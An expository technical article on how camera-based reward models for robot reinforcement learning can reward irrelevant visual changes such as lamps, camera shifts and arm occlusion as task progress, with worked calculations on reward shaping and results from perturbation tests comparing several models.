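# Irrelevant visual changes counted as task progress by robot reward models

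## How a robot is rewarded for a change between images

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a score for each attempt. Engineers used to write a scoring formula by hand for each task, using measured quantities such as the distance between a gripper and a part. Many researchers now compute the score from camera images, using neural networks trained on large collections of pictures and video. This saves a lot of work, but the score can rise when the picture changes even if the task has not advanced.

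Suppose a robot arm is instructed to put a red cube in a bowl on a table. A fixed camera films the table, and the robot's goal picture is a photograph of the same table with the cube in the bowl, taken the evening before with a desk lamp on. Every second, a program measures how closely the camera image resembles the goal picture and rewards the robot for any improvement. When someone switches the lamp on, the table takes on the yellowish tint of the goal picture and the resemblance increases. The robot is rewarded for whatever its arm was doing at the time, even though the cube has not moved.

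The robot learns by reinforcement learning. At each step it receives an observation (here an image), chooses an action and gets a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, and one attempt from start to end is an execution, or rollout. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards over an execution, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ a little below 1. That sum is the training algorithm's only definition of the task.

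To compare images, most systems first use a network to turn each one into an embedding, a vector of numbers. The network is trained to give images with related content vectors that are close together. The whole image affects the vector, and usually no single number in it represents the cube or the lamp.

A reward model is a learned model that scores a robot's behaviour from images and a task description. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) list 114 of them in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. Many use one of four methods to compute a score from images. Some of these methods produce image-difference rewards in the strict sense, computed from how the observation, or its closeness to a goal, changed between two moments. Others score one moment at a time and measure change only when successive scores are subtracted.

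### Distance to a goal picture

The program in the cube example follows a formula that Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, made widely known under the abbreviation VIP. Write φ for the network that produces the embedding, and d for the straight-line distance between two embeddings. The reward for one step is

r = d(φ(before), φ(goal)) − d(φ(after), φ(goal)).

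If the distance to the goal picture was 10.0 before the lamp came on and 9.2 afterwards, the robot receives a reward of 0.8. Ma and colleagues credit this subtraction to earlier work from 2021 and 2022. Their own contribution in VIP was the network, φ. They trained it on first-person videos of people doing everyday things, with no robot footage, so that the distance between a frame and the last frame of its clip reflects how many steps remain. They keep φ frozen while the policy learns, and the user supplies only a goal picture.

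VIP worked well enough that later work followed its approach. On four real tabletop tasks with about 20 demonstrations each, a policy that gave more weight to high-reward steps succeeded in 60 to 100 percent of trials, compared with 10 to 50 percent for plain imitation with the same network. In a simulated kitchen, VIP's reward correlated closely with a hand-written reward on 8 of 12 tasks in "at least one camera view" out of three, which suggests that the position of the camera matters.

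In the same kitchen, Ma and colleagues computed rewards with other image networks, keeping the formula unchanged, and had a planner search for the action sequences with the highest reward. As the search grew more thorough, VIP's success rate rose to 44 percent, while several of the other networks did worse. Those networks evidently gave high scores to states that had little to do with the task. The experiment does not show which features of the images produced those scores, so it is evidence of bad rewards in general but only weak evidence about the effects of lamps or cameras.

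The formula uses only the two frames it subtracts, with no instruction or list of relevant objects, so it does not treat the cube differently from anything else in the scene. The lamp, the camera angle and the arm's resting place in the goal picture are as much a part of the goal as the cube in the bowl.

Recent systems still use visual references but get them from different sources. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) reuses the image encoder from a robot's existing vision-language-action model, a policy that turns images and an instruction into movements. It builds the references from the demonstrations that trained the policy, and the paper cites VIP as one of its forerunners. HiRE, another method in the survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues, compares the current frame with stored frames from successes and from the ends of failed attempts, so resembling a known failure can lower a state's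 reward.

### Similarity to a sentence

A goal picture is awkward to produce, since someone has to do the task first. Language avoids this. CLIP, a pair of networks from 2021, embeds images and sentences in one common space, where a picture and its caption end up pointing in nearly the same direction. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used that directly:

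r(state) = cos(CLIP(image), CLIP(sentence)).

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses from single sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", with a 100 percent success rate as judged by one of the researchers. It never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg.

This formula scores each state without comparing it to an earlier one, and the learning algorithm adds up the scores. If a lamp raises the similarity from 0.24 to 0.26, the robot therefore receives slightly more reward at every step while the lamp stays on, whereas the VIP formula gives extra reward only once, when the light changes. There is also no goal image to match, so the lamp only has to make the scene look slightly more like the kind of photograph that people caption with those words.

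A side experiment showed how much the look of a scene matters. Training on a humanoid task reached 36 percent success with the simulator's original textures and camera, 91 percent with changed textures, and 100 percent when the camera was moved as well. Rocamonde and colleagues attributed their failures to the limits of the CLIP models of the day and found the rewards robust once the model was large enough. The humanoid learned its poses only with rewards from the largest public CLIP model. Their argument is reasonable on whether the reward is good enough to learn from, but it does not settle whether an irrelevant change still affects the score. As a remedy, they also tried adding a second sentence that describes the neutral scene.

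By 2026, raw cosine similarity had mostly become a starting point for trained scorers. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a small network to rank states as a hand-written reward would, using two image embeddings and an embedded goal description. Like the CLIP reward, the network uses only the current moment, but its training target ties the score to object positions and conditions in the scene, at least for scenes like those in the training data.

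### Comparing two moments

A before-and-after comparator uses a network to estimate the change directly, instead of calculating it by subtraction. The fullest example is the General Reward Model of Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*. It is a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. It takes a task description, pictures of the starting state and the goal state, and two sets of pictures labelled "before" and "after", each from several cameras at once. It outputs a number between −1 and 1, called the hop, for how far the "after" state has advanced from the "before" state.

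The scale of the hop depends on where the robot stands. Let Φ be progress from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal. For a step forward,

hop = [Φ(after) − Φ(before)] / [1 − Φ(before)],

and for a step back,

hop = [Φ(after) − Φ(before)] / Φ(before).

If a robot's progress rises from 0.5 to 0.75, it has covered half of the remaining distance, so the hop is +0.5. If its progress falls from 0.5 to 0.25, it has lost half of what it had gained, so the hop is −0.5. To turn hops back into progress, the system starts at zero and adds each positive hop times the distance remaining, or each negative hop times the progress so far. The total therefore stays between 0 and 1. Because small errors accumulate over successive hops, Tan and colleagues average this total with estimates from two direct comparisons, one of the current state with the starting state and one of the current state with the goal.

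The training labels come from demonstrations. People mark the key moments, software adds evenly spaced states between them, and the i-th of M states counts as progress i/M. The model was trained on about 35 million image pairs from some 3,400 hours of robot, simulated and human video. Some pairs are labeled zero because little progress separates their two states. These pairs should teach the model that images can differ without progress on the task, but both images in a pair come from the same recording, so their lighting and camera position will usually be nearly identical.

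The obvious reward is then the increment Φ(after) − Φ(before). Tan and colleagues reject it because, once later rewards are discounted, it favours a robot that reaches a fairly good state and stays there. Their final version is

r = r_gold + γΦ(after) − Φ(before),

where r_gold is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. Without this version, average success on three real tasks fell from 85 to 41 percent. In their automated setup, though, completion means that the estimated progress has reached 0.95. The bonus for finishing and the payment along the way both rest on the same reading of the same pictures.

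The comparator has no record of what happened between the "before" and "after" images or why the picture changed. If the arm carries the cube away and brings it back, the comparator receives the same pair of images as it would if the arm had never touched the cube.

Other systems of this kind include VLAC (2025), which predicts a signed change in progress between two images and whether the task is done, and TimeRewarder (2025), which predicts the signed time between two frames. Large Reward Models (2026) offer a comparison of two frames as one of three interfaces. A second version of Robo-Dopamine adds the history of the execution to the pair. General-purpose models can also be prompted to compare two images. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested seven of them with a prompt that included the line "Ignore appearance changes that do not affect the task." The prompt also required an answer of +1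 or −1, with no option for "unchanged", so a pair of images that differ only in the lamp must count as progress or as a setback, however capable the model is.

### Estimating progress from video

Progress estimators use the video so far and the instruction to estimate how far along the task is. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on top of frozen image and text embeddings. The training target is t/T for frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames, and zero for a video that does not match the instruction.

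Demonstrations rarely contain failures, so Zhang and colleagues create them by playing part of a clip backwards. A robot that has just grasped a cup then appears to let it go, and the target score falls with each frame. This trains the network to lower its score. However, the arm, the shadows and the cup all run backwards together, so the falling target alone does not teach the network to track the cup rather than the other changes. Only the first frame has a position marker, because if every frame had one, the network could predict progress from the frame number.

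For training the policy, ReWiND adds the outputs up. The reward at step t is

r = progress(frames 1 to t, instruction) + bonus if the task has succeeded,

and in the experiments a person supplied the success signal. Other systems subtract instead. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, which the survey also covers, estimates the number of steps still to go and pays for the decrease from one moment to the next. Both uses inherit the same estimate. If the lamp raises it from 0.40 to 0.45, a summing system pays 0.05 more at each step while the higher estimate lasts, and a subtracting system pays 0.05 at the switch.

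*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newer and much larger of the two models. Robometer starts from an open vision-language model with four billion parameters and learns from more than a million executions, including failures, on 21 kinds of robot. It outputs a progress value from 0 to 1 and a success prediction for every frame of a video. When given two videos, it also judges which execution does the task better. This comparison helps with training because a failed attempt has no obvious progress value but is clearly worse than a successful attempt at the same task. On a real robot arm, reinforcement learning with Robometer's rewards and automatic success signal raised a policy's success rate at putting a bowl on a table from 20 to 85 percent in about 45 minutes.

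An estimator has more context than a comparator, since an object hidden behind the arm may still be visible in an earlier frame. But Robometer takes only eight frames per video, always including the first and the current one, and Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues name poor memory for specific past events as a limitation. Neither model receives the positions of the objects. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that the label t/T measures elapsed time, which matches task progress only while the demonstration goes well. Anything else in the picture that changes steadily from start to finish fits the label equally well.

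### Changes that leave the task where it was

All of these forms compute the reward from the whole image or its features, but the task depends on only a small part of the image. A nuisance change is a change in the image that leaves the state of the task the same. False progress is positive reward for a nuisance change, or for any other change that does not serve the instruction. Five kinds of change come up often.

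| Kind of change | In the cube scene | Can the robot cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Someone switches on the lamp | Hardly, apart from the arm's own shadow |
| Camera pose | Someone knocks the tripod | Not with a fixed camera, short of a collision; constantly with a camera on the wrist |
| Occlusion by the arm | The forearm stops between the camera and the cube | Yes |
| Background motion | A colleague walks past behind the table | No |
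| Distractor objects | A blue block next to the cube changes place | Yes, if the block is within reach |

Whether the robot can cause a visual change (last column) matters more than how much the change affects the score. When a colleague walks past, the reward may jump regardless of what the arm is doing. Over many executions, no particular action earns more reward as a result, unless the colleague always passes at the same point in the task. The jumps are noise, which can slow or spoil learning but doesn't give the robot anything to repeat. With a controllable nuisance, which is one that the robot's own actions can cause, the robot can learn to repeat those actions. If stopping the forearm in front of the cube raises the score today, it will probably do so tomorrow, and trial and error tends to find such actions.

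If dimming the lights in a recorded execution changes the reward, then the reward is sensitive to light. This does not show that a robot would learn to exploit that sensitivity, because most robots cannot change the lighting. A robot that can would learn to do so only if its policy discovered the behavior during training and the behavior earned more reward than doing the task.

A gripper has to cover part of the cube to pick it up, so a reward that penalized every occlusion would also penalize good grasps. Tan and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with single-camera reward models to occlusion, such as a hand covering a block during stacking, so they add wrist cameras. These give a close view of contacts that a tripod camera misses.

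When the camera is mounted on the robot's wrist, every arm movement changes the camera pose, so the robot's actions affect what the camera records. Tilting the gripper can put the cube outside the frame, and the resulting image can miss a completed placement as easily as a failed one. When Liang, Lin and colleagues labelled real executions, they judged the state of the task from whichever cameras showed it.

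Changes involving distractors are the hardest to tell from progress on the task. If the arm puts the blue block in the bowl instead of the red cube, the grasp, transport and release have all gone well, and the final image shows an object in the bowl, as the goal picture does. The mistake can be detected only by checking whether the object is the one named in the instruction. Whether moving a distractor counts as progress also depends on the situation. If a blue block fills the bowl, it has to come out before the red cube can go in, so lifting it is a real step towards the goal, although on camera it may look much like any other handling of the wrong object.

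## Analysis: when an irrelevant change earns reward

A simple calculation shows how switching on a lamp can earn more reward than doing half the task. It uses the VIP formula, in which the reward is the decrease in embedding distance to a goal image. The numbers are invented, and the embedding is simpler than any real network's.

### A lamp and a goal picture

Suppose the embedding consists of two numbers. The first measures task progress, from 0 when the red cube is on the table to 1 when it is in the bowl. The second measures lighting, from 0 for the daylight in which the robot starts to 1 for the evening light in the goal picture. The robot starts at (0, 0) and the goal picture is at (1, 1), so the distance between them is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.414.

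Switching on the desk lamp reproduces most of the evening light and moves the scene to (0, 0.8). The distance falls to √(1² + 0.2²) = 1.020, and the robot earns 0.39. If the robot instead does half the task in daylight, the scene moves to (0.5, 0), the distance falls to √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.118, and it earns only 0.30. The table repeats the calculation for a goal picture taken in the same daylight, which lies at (1, 0).

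| Change from the start | Scene moves to | Reward, evening goal picture | Reward, daylight goal picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | (0, 0.8) | +0.39 | −0.28 |
| Half the task | (0.5, 0) | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| Whole task | (1, 0) | +0.41 | +1.00 |
| Whole task, lamp on | (1, 0.8) | +1.21 | +0.20 |

With the daylight picture, switching the lamp on lowers the robot's reward by 0.28, and switching it off restores that amount. The reward still responds to light, but the lighting is already right when the robot starts, so changing it can at best recover an earlier loss.

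It therefore helps to photograph the goal under the conditions in which the robot will start. Any difference between the starting scene and the goal picture that is unrelated to the task adds distance, and removing it earns reward. A mismatch also weakens the reward for the task itself. With the lamp untouched, finishing in daylight earns 1.00 with the matching picture but only 0.41 with the evening one. If the goal picture differed from the start in four irrelevant ways, each by one unit, finishing would earn √5 − √4 = 0.24.

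The same reasoning applies to the arm, which, unlike the lamp, is under the robot's control. A goal picture taken at the end of a demonstration often shows the arm in its final pose, such as above the bowl with the gripper open. If the second number now measures the arm's position, from 0 at rest to 1 above the bowl, then moving the empty arm above the bowl brings the scene to (0, 1) and earns 0.41. Putting the cube in the bowl and returning the arm to rest earns the same. The arm usually covers far more of the image than the cube does, so moving it may well change the second number more than moving the cube changes the first. If the goal were at (1, 2), the empty reach would earn 1.24 and the cube alone 0.24.

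The robot would still earn the most reward by matching the whole picture, with the cube in the bowl and the arm above it. The empty reach is a problem mainly during training, because a robot that has not yet learned to grasp can find it easily. Photographing the goal with the arm at rest removes the reward for an empty reach, but reaching for the bowl then reduces the reward by 0.41. A robot that places the cube but leaves its arm at the bowl earns a total of zero, and it earns the full 1.00 only after it withdraws the arm.

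### How false credit adds up

Training depends on the total over an execution, so a single false reward matters less than what remains of it at the end. Without discounting, the differences cancel in a chain. If the distances at successive steps are d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on up to d_T, the total is

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_T₋₁ − d_T) = d₀ − d_T.

Such a sum telescopes, so a lamp that goes on and off again adds nothing to the total, however often it happens. If the lamp is still on at the end and the task has not progressed, it adds its full 0.39.

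This protection disappears if the designer sets every negative reward to zero. Each switching-on then earns 0.39 and each switching-off loses nothing. Four rounds earn 1.58, more than the 1.41 for a perfect match with the goal picture. In a well-known case published in 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm made this mistake with a simulated bicycle (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). They rewarded a learning program for riding towards a goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The bicycle went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point.

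Rewards that score each moment separately do not telescope either. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), who propose *MARVL* as a method for correcting image-and-text rewards, point out that irrelevant actions often receive small but steady positive scores, because almost any picture of a robot at a table matches the instruction to some degree. A false score of 0.01 per step adds up to 2 over 200 steps, twice a completion bonus of 1.

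Discounting brings back some of the false credit that telescoping removes. Suppose a nuisance change raises the estimated progress by 0.2 at step 10 and reverses at step 20, with a discount factor γ of 0.95. The gain counts for 0.2 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.120 and the loss for 0.2 × 0.95²⁰ = 0.072, so the robot keeps a net credit of about 0.048. With γ at 0.99, it would keep 0.017.

Tan and colleagues derive the general rule in the appendix to *Robo-Dopamine*. If Φₜ is the estimated progress at step t, the discounted sum of the plain differences over an endless execution equals

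−Φ₀ + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …).

At every step, the robot in effect earns a fraction 1 − γ of the current progress estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct. At γ = 0.95, false progress of 0.2 earns 0.01 per step for as long as it lasts. Holding the change therefore earns more than repeating it. A false gain that begins at step 10 and never reverses earns a total of 0.12 after discounting.

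### Chained hops

Robo-Dopamine updates its running total differently, because a positive hop is a fraction of the remaining distance and a negative hop is a fraction of the progress so far. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 and a lamp turning on causes a false hop of +0.3. The update adds 0.3 × 0.5, which makes 0.65. When the lamp goes off and the comparator outputs −0.3, the update subtracts 0.3 × 0.65 and leaves 0.455, which is 0.045 below the original estimate even though the scene is back to its original state.

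A comparator that followed the definition of the hop exactly would output −0.23 for the return, since 0.15 is 23 percent of 0.65, and the estimate would go back to 0.5. The error arises when the network outputs values of equal size and opposite sign for a change and its reversal, which is an easy mistake for a network to make.

At the start of a task, the same mistake raises the robot's progress estimate. Hops of +0.3 and −0.3 move the estimate from 0 to 0.30 and then to 0.21. A second round ends at 0.31 and a third at 0.36, and further rounds approach 0.41, even though the robot has not begun the task.

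Averaging the running total with direct comparisons to the starting and goal pictures reduces this drift. Once the lamp is off, both direct comparisons use the same image as before it was turned on, so only a third of the drift remains after averaging, and it shrinks further at each later step. Averaging does not help while the lamp stays on, because all three estimates then depend on the altered image. On three real tasks, average success was 85 percent with all three estimates, 70 percent with the running total alone, and 66 and 63 percent with the two direct comparisons used separately. These results support averaging, but the test does not separate errors caused by irrelevant changes from other errors.

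An optional check gives less weight to an update when the two direct comparisons disagree, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. But a lamp that makes the scene look less like the start and more like the goal raises both estimates together, so the update may keep its full weight.

### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Robo-Dopamine's final reward uses a form with a mathematical guarantee, which applies when the robot already has a true reward, such as 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The true reward gives no guidance until the robot first succeeds, so engineers add a second reward to help it get there. This practice is called reward shaping.

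Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, established which additions are safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called the potential, to each state. The added reward must be

F = γΦ(after) − Φ(before).

The true reward and the true reward plus F then have the same optimal policies. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

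The proof rests on telescoping. Over an endless execution the discounted sum of F is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀.

Only the starting state appears in the result, so all policies with the same start lose the same amount and keep their ranking. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

The potential does not have to be accurate. If a nuisance change raises Φ by 0.2 at step 10 and reverses at step 20, the robot receives 0.19 when the change occurs, loses 0.01 at each of the next nine steps, and loses 0.20 at the reversal. After discounting, these amounts sum to exactly zero, whereas plain differences left 0.048. Multiplying Φ(after) by γ reduces the reward at every step that ends with a high potential, and these reductions cancel what the robot would otherwise gain by staying there.

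Many learning algorithms store an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding F has the same effect on learning as starting those estimates at the values of the potential. A potential that is too high under lamplight therefore acts as a bad initial estimate, which the learner can correct with later experience of the true reward.

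Executions on real robots end, so the last potential no longer vanishes. If an execution stops after T steps, the sum of F is γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀. A robot that stops at step 20 with its arm in a position that falsely adds 0.2 to the potential keeps 0.07 of it in that sum. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) therefore sets the potential of every final state to zero.

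Müller and Kudenko use image judgments as a potential. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images and picks the one closer to the goal, and a second network learns a score from these choices. They scale the score to lie between 0 and 0.9 and use it as Φ, while the simulator supplies a true reward of 1 for success. Since the potential never exceeds 0.9, the step that completes the task always earns at least 0.1. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, used a network of this kind as the reward itself, so higher scores for lamplit images could have changed which policy was best.

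Müller and Kudenko argue that, with shaping, wrong judgments can only reduce the gain in learning speed. Their argument holds for the optimal policy, but a robot with a few hours of training may never reach that policy, and a misleading potential can leave the robot with a worse one when training ends.

*Reward-Zero* (2026) computes its potential from the similarity between a caption of the current scene and a description of the goal, after a language model has expanded both. Lighting can affect this potential only by changing the caption, but a more detailed caption is more likely to mention lighting.

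All of these guarantees are relative to the true reward. If there is no true reward and F is the only reward, every policy earns −Φ₀, including one that never moves the arm. Every policy is therefore optimal, so the theorem still holds but gives no reason to prefer a policy that does the task.

Plain visual differences, as in VIP, do favour some policies over others. Ma and colleagues split their reward into two parts. If S is the negative distance to the goal picture, then

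S(after) − S(before) = (1 − γ)S(after) + [γS(after) − S(before)].

Ma and colleagues write that the bracket, a shaping term, preserves the optimal policy. That policy is optimal for the first part, which rewards resemblance to the goal picture. If switching the lamp increases the resemblance, the optimal policy for that reward includes switching it whenever the robot can reach the switch.

### Robo-Dopamine's claim of invariance

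Tan and colleagues say that their shaping speeds up learning without changing the optimal policy. Their reward has the required form. The sum telescopes even though their Φ depends on a running total instead of on the current state alone, provided that the value added at one step is the value subtracted at the next.

The automated completion reward is the weak point because it depends on the same estimate. The theorem then preserves the policies that are best at raising the estimate to the 0.95 threshold, but if the estimate is wrong, those policies may not do the task. At an estimated progress of 0.90, a nuisance change that adds 0.05 would trigger the reward. A false hop of +0.5 would add that much, because it covers half of the remaining distance of 0.10. Shaping cannot remove this error because it leaves the completion reward intact.

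The proof also assumes an endless execution, and the reward formula does not set the final potential to zero. An execution that reaches its time limit with a falsely high estimate can therefore keep some of the false credit.

The experiments support a narrower claim. Tan and colleagues report that without the shaping, the robot stopped at states that were good enough, as their analysis of plain differences predicts. In another comparison, a model that had not been adapted to the new task with a single demonstration sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalized good ones, and average success was 63 percent. It is unclear from this result whether robots learned to produce false completions or simply learned more slowly. If a person or an independent sensor judged completion, the guarantee would apply to the task itself.

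### Noise or target

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result about rewards that a learning agent cannot influence. They call a part of the state exogenous if it changes in the same way whatever the agent does, like the number of customers using a mobile phone network. In the cube scene, the colleague walking past the table is exogenous. Suppose the total reward is the sum of one part that depends only on exogenous variables and another part that may depend on everything. The value of the best policy then splits in the same way:

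V(whole state) = V_exo(exogenous part) + V_end(whole state).

No choice of action affects V_exo, so any policy that is best for the second part is best for the whole.

Dietterich and colleagues gauge how much such noise slows learning with an upper bound on the number of executions needed to estimate a policy's average return to a given accuracy. The bound grows in proportion to the variance of the return. If the task contributes a variance of 0.04 and passers-by independently add 0.12, the bound quadruples. On a physical robot, the extra executions could take days.

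The result holds only if the two parts are added together, and the VIP distance does not combine them that way. In the lamp example, half the task earns 0.30 in daylight but 0.48 with the lamp already on. If the designer also subtracts 0.40 for the effort of moving, half the task is worth doing with the lamp on but not in daylight, so the best action depends on a light the robot does not control.

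The result also assumes that the execution has a fixed length. A reward that scores each step separately may add 0.02 per step while the lamp is on. If finishing the task ends the execution, the robot earns more of this extra reward by finishing late, even though it cannot change the lamp.

When the robot can cause the nuisance change itself, its actions affect the false reward, and the best policy is the one with the highest sum of real and false reward. The robot may be able to collect both, for instance by putting the cube in the bowl and then resting its arm where the picture scores well. The two rewards conflict more when the false one depends on leaving the task unfinished, as when the arm must stay in front of the cube.

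Covering the cube can earn a robot more than completing the task. Under plain differences with γ = 0.95, suppose that covering the cube raises the estimate from 0 to 0.5 at step 5 and that the robot holds the pose indefinitely. It earns 0.5 × 0.95⁵ = 0.39. A robot whose estimate stays at 0 until it completes the task at step 30, and then rises to 1, earns 0.95³⁰ = 0.21. Partial credit along the way would narrow or close the gap, and a robot in training would still have to find the behavior of covering the cube. With a true completion reward of 1 and correct shaping, covering the cube earns nothing and completing the task still earns 0.21.

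### Limits of the two-number example

The example gives the lamp axis and the task axis the same length. The next table shows that the result depends heavily on that choice. In each row, the lamp removes 80 percent of the difference in lighting.

| Length of lighting axis (task axis = 1) | Reward for the lamp | Reward for half the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.12 |

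The change in the lamp would account for almost none of the reward if the network responds weakly to light, and almost all of it if the network responds strongly. Geometry alone cannot determine how strongly a real network responds.

Zhou and colleagues give some reason to worry about changes in camera viewpoint. They took images of five simulated tasks from three viewpoints and embedded them with an image-and-text network. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the images grouped by viewpoint instead of by task. Such maps preserve neighbourhoods better than distances, so the grouping does not show how far a change of camera moves an embedding, but it suggests that changing the camera can affect the embedding more than changing the task.

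Real embeddings also lack separate axes for task and lighting. Yellow light changes the cube's apparent colour, and the arm casts a shadow that moves with it, so a change in one number of the embedding may reflect several changes in the scene. One remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose is to project onto the direction from start to goal, but this would not separate task from lighting if the goal picture were lit differently from the start picture.

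Distance in a real embedding also doesn't shrink smoothly as the task advances. Zhou and colleagues plotted the reward along a successful execution of a button-pressing task and found that it often fluctuated or fell as the robot approached the goal. The same lamp could add reward at one point in an execution and subtract it at another, so its effect has to be measured on the network in question, at several stages of the task.

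## Perturbation tests: the same execution under other light and other cameras

A perturbation test measures how strongly a trained reward model responds to light or viewpoint. Researchers take a recording of a robot doing a task, alter the recording's appearance, and score both versions with the model. The robot makes the same movements in both, so any difference between the scores comes from the appearance alone. The test requires no training run and, for real recordings, no further time on the robot.

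In a simulator, researchers can replay the same movements and render them from another camera or under different lighting. With a recording of a real robot, they have to edit the images, for example by darkening, tinting or warping them, unless a second camera filmed the same execution.

The timing of the alteration matters as much as its size. As an invented example, suppose a progress estimator scores five moments of a recording in which the robot advances steadily, and a lamp adds 0.1 to the estimate for any moment when it is on.

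| Lighting | Estimated progress | Average | Increase from one moment to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp off | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Lamp on throughout | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Lamp on from the third moment | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |

When the lamp is on throughout, the average score rises by 25 percent, but a reward based on increases in the score stays the same. When the lamp comes on partway, the average rises by only 15 percent, but one of the increases doubles, and the extra 0.1 is false progress. A large shift in the average can therefore occur without any false progress.

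The shift cancels only if the lamp adds the same amount to every estimate. If it halved every estimate, it would also halve every increase, and the robot would receive less reward for real progress. Even a constant shift matters where completion depends on a threshold, as in Robo-Dopamine's automated setup.

### Camera and lighting shifts in four reward models

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own reward model, DiTaR, with ReWiND, VIPER and Diffusion Reward. ReWiND is the progress estimator that learns partly from clips played backwards. VIPER and Diffusion Reward are older models that score how well the robot's images match what a video generator trained on expert videos would produce. After a processing stage meant to discard irrelevant parts of the image, DiTaR scores how well the latest movement fits a learned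 model of the task and rewards increases in that score.

The recordings show successful executions in MetaWorld (a set of simulated tabletop tasks) and on real robots. Each cell in the table gives the percentage change in reward, first for MetaWorld and then for the real videos. The first three rows give only the size of the change, while the last three also give its direction.

| Alteration | ReWiND | VIPER | Diffusion Reward | DiTaR |
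|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pose shifted | 59.5 / 60.8 | 44.6 / 10.2 | 42.8 / 32.3 | 24.3 / 4.2 |
| Camera turned 8 degrees sideways | 55.0 / 30.0 | 40.9 / 16.1 | 44.7 / 34.7 | 28.3 / 4.3 |
| Heavy lighting change | 30.1 / 10.2 | 49.7 / 29.5 | 39.3 / 21.0 | 19.4 / 1.6 |
| Neighbouring frames shuffled | +0.1 / +0.2 | −10.2 / −10.0 | −0.6 / +0.1 | −22.2 / −3.2 |
| Frames displaced by up to two places | +1.5 / +0.6 | −4.7 / −5.5 | −0.3 / −0.2 | −19.1 / −4.2 |
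| Longer chunks shuffled | −15.9 / +19.1 | −9.3 / −11.8 | +0.5 / −1.6 | −28.9 / −7.0 |

On the real videos, shifting the camera changed ReWiND's reward by 60.8 percent, and turning it 8 degrees changed the reward by 30.0 percent. A knock to a tripod could easily cause such a turn, which moves the centre of the view by about 14 centimetres at a distance of one metre. Changes in lighting affected ReWiND's reward much less, by 10.2 percent, but affected VIPER's more than either camera change did. Testing a reward model under new lighting therefore gives little indication of how it will behave when the camera moves.

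DiTaR shifted least in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 4.3 percent on real videos and by 19 to 28 percent on MetaWorld. A model that gave every image the same score would not shift at all, but it would be useless as a reward. Li and colleagues therefore also scrambled the order of the frames without changing the images themselves. A good reward should react to scrambling, and DiTaR's fell each time.

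DiTaR's reward is steadier than its rivals', but the table shows that it changes about as much when the camera moves as when the frames are out of order. On MetaWorld, out-of-order frames lowered it by 19 to 29 percent, almost exactly the range of its shifts under new cameras and light. On the real videos, shuffling neighbouring frames lowered it by 3.2 percent, and shifting the camera changed it by 4.2 percent. It fell further, by 26.4 percent, on 16 real videos in which duplicated frames made the scene repeatedly stand still. The rewards from VIPER and Diffusion Reward rose on those videos, by 5.3 and 6.8 percent.

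The scrambling test suits DiTaR better than ReWiND. If a progress estimator scored every image correctly, swapping neighbouring frames would not change the average score, because the images are the same. ReWiND's tiny response to the swap is therefore not a fault. Its 19.1 percent rise on real videos with shuffled chunks is harder to justify, since no image in them shows more progress than before.

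Li and colleagues also varied the angle of the turn on ManiSkill, another set of simulated tasks.

| Camera turn | ReWiND's shift as a multiple of DiTaR's | Videos in which DiTaR shifted less |
|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees | 3.8 | 82% |
| 8 degrees | 5.2 | 86% |
| 16 degrees | 4.8 | 86% |
| 24 degrees | 10.7 | 100% |
| 32 degrees | 6.6 | 100% |

At the angles an accidental knock might produce, ReWiND did at least as well in roughly one video in six. Results at the largest angles are hard to interpret because, with a 60-degree field of view, a 32-degree turn pushes more than half of the original scene out of the picture, possibly including the object. If the object has left the picture and the score stays the same, the score is not tracking the object.

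### Problems of comparison

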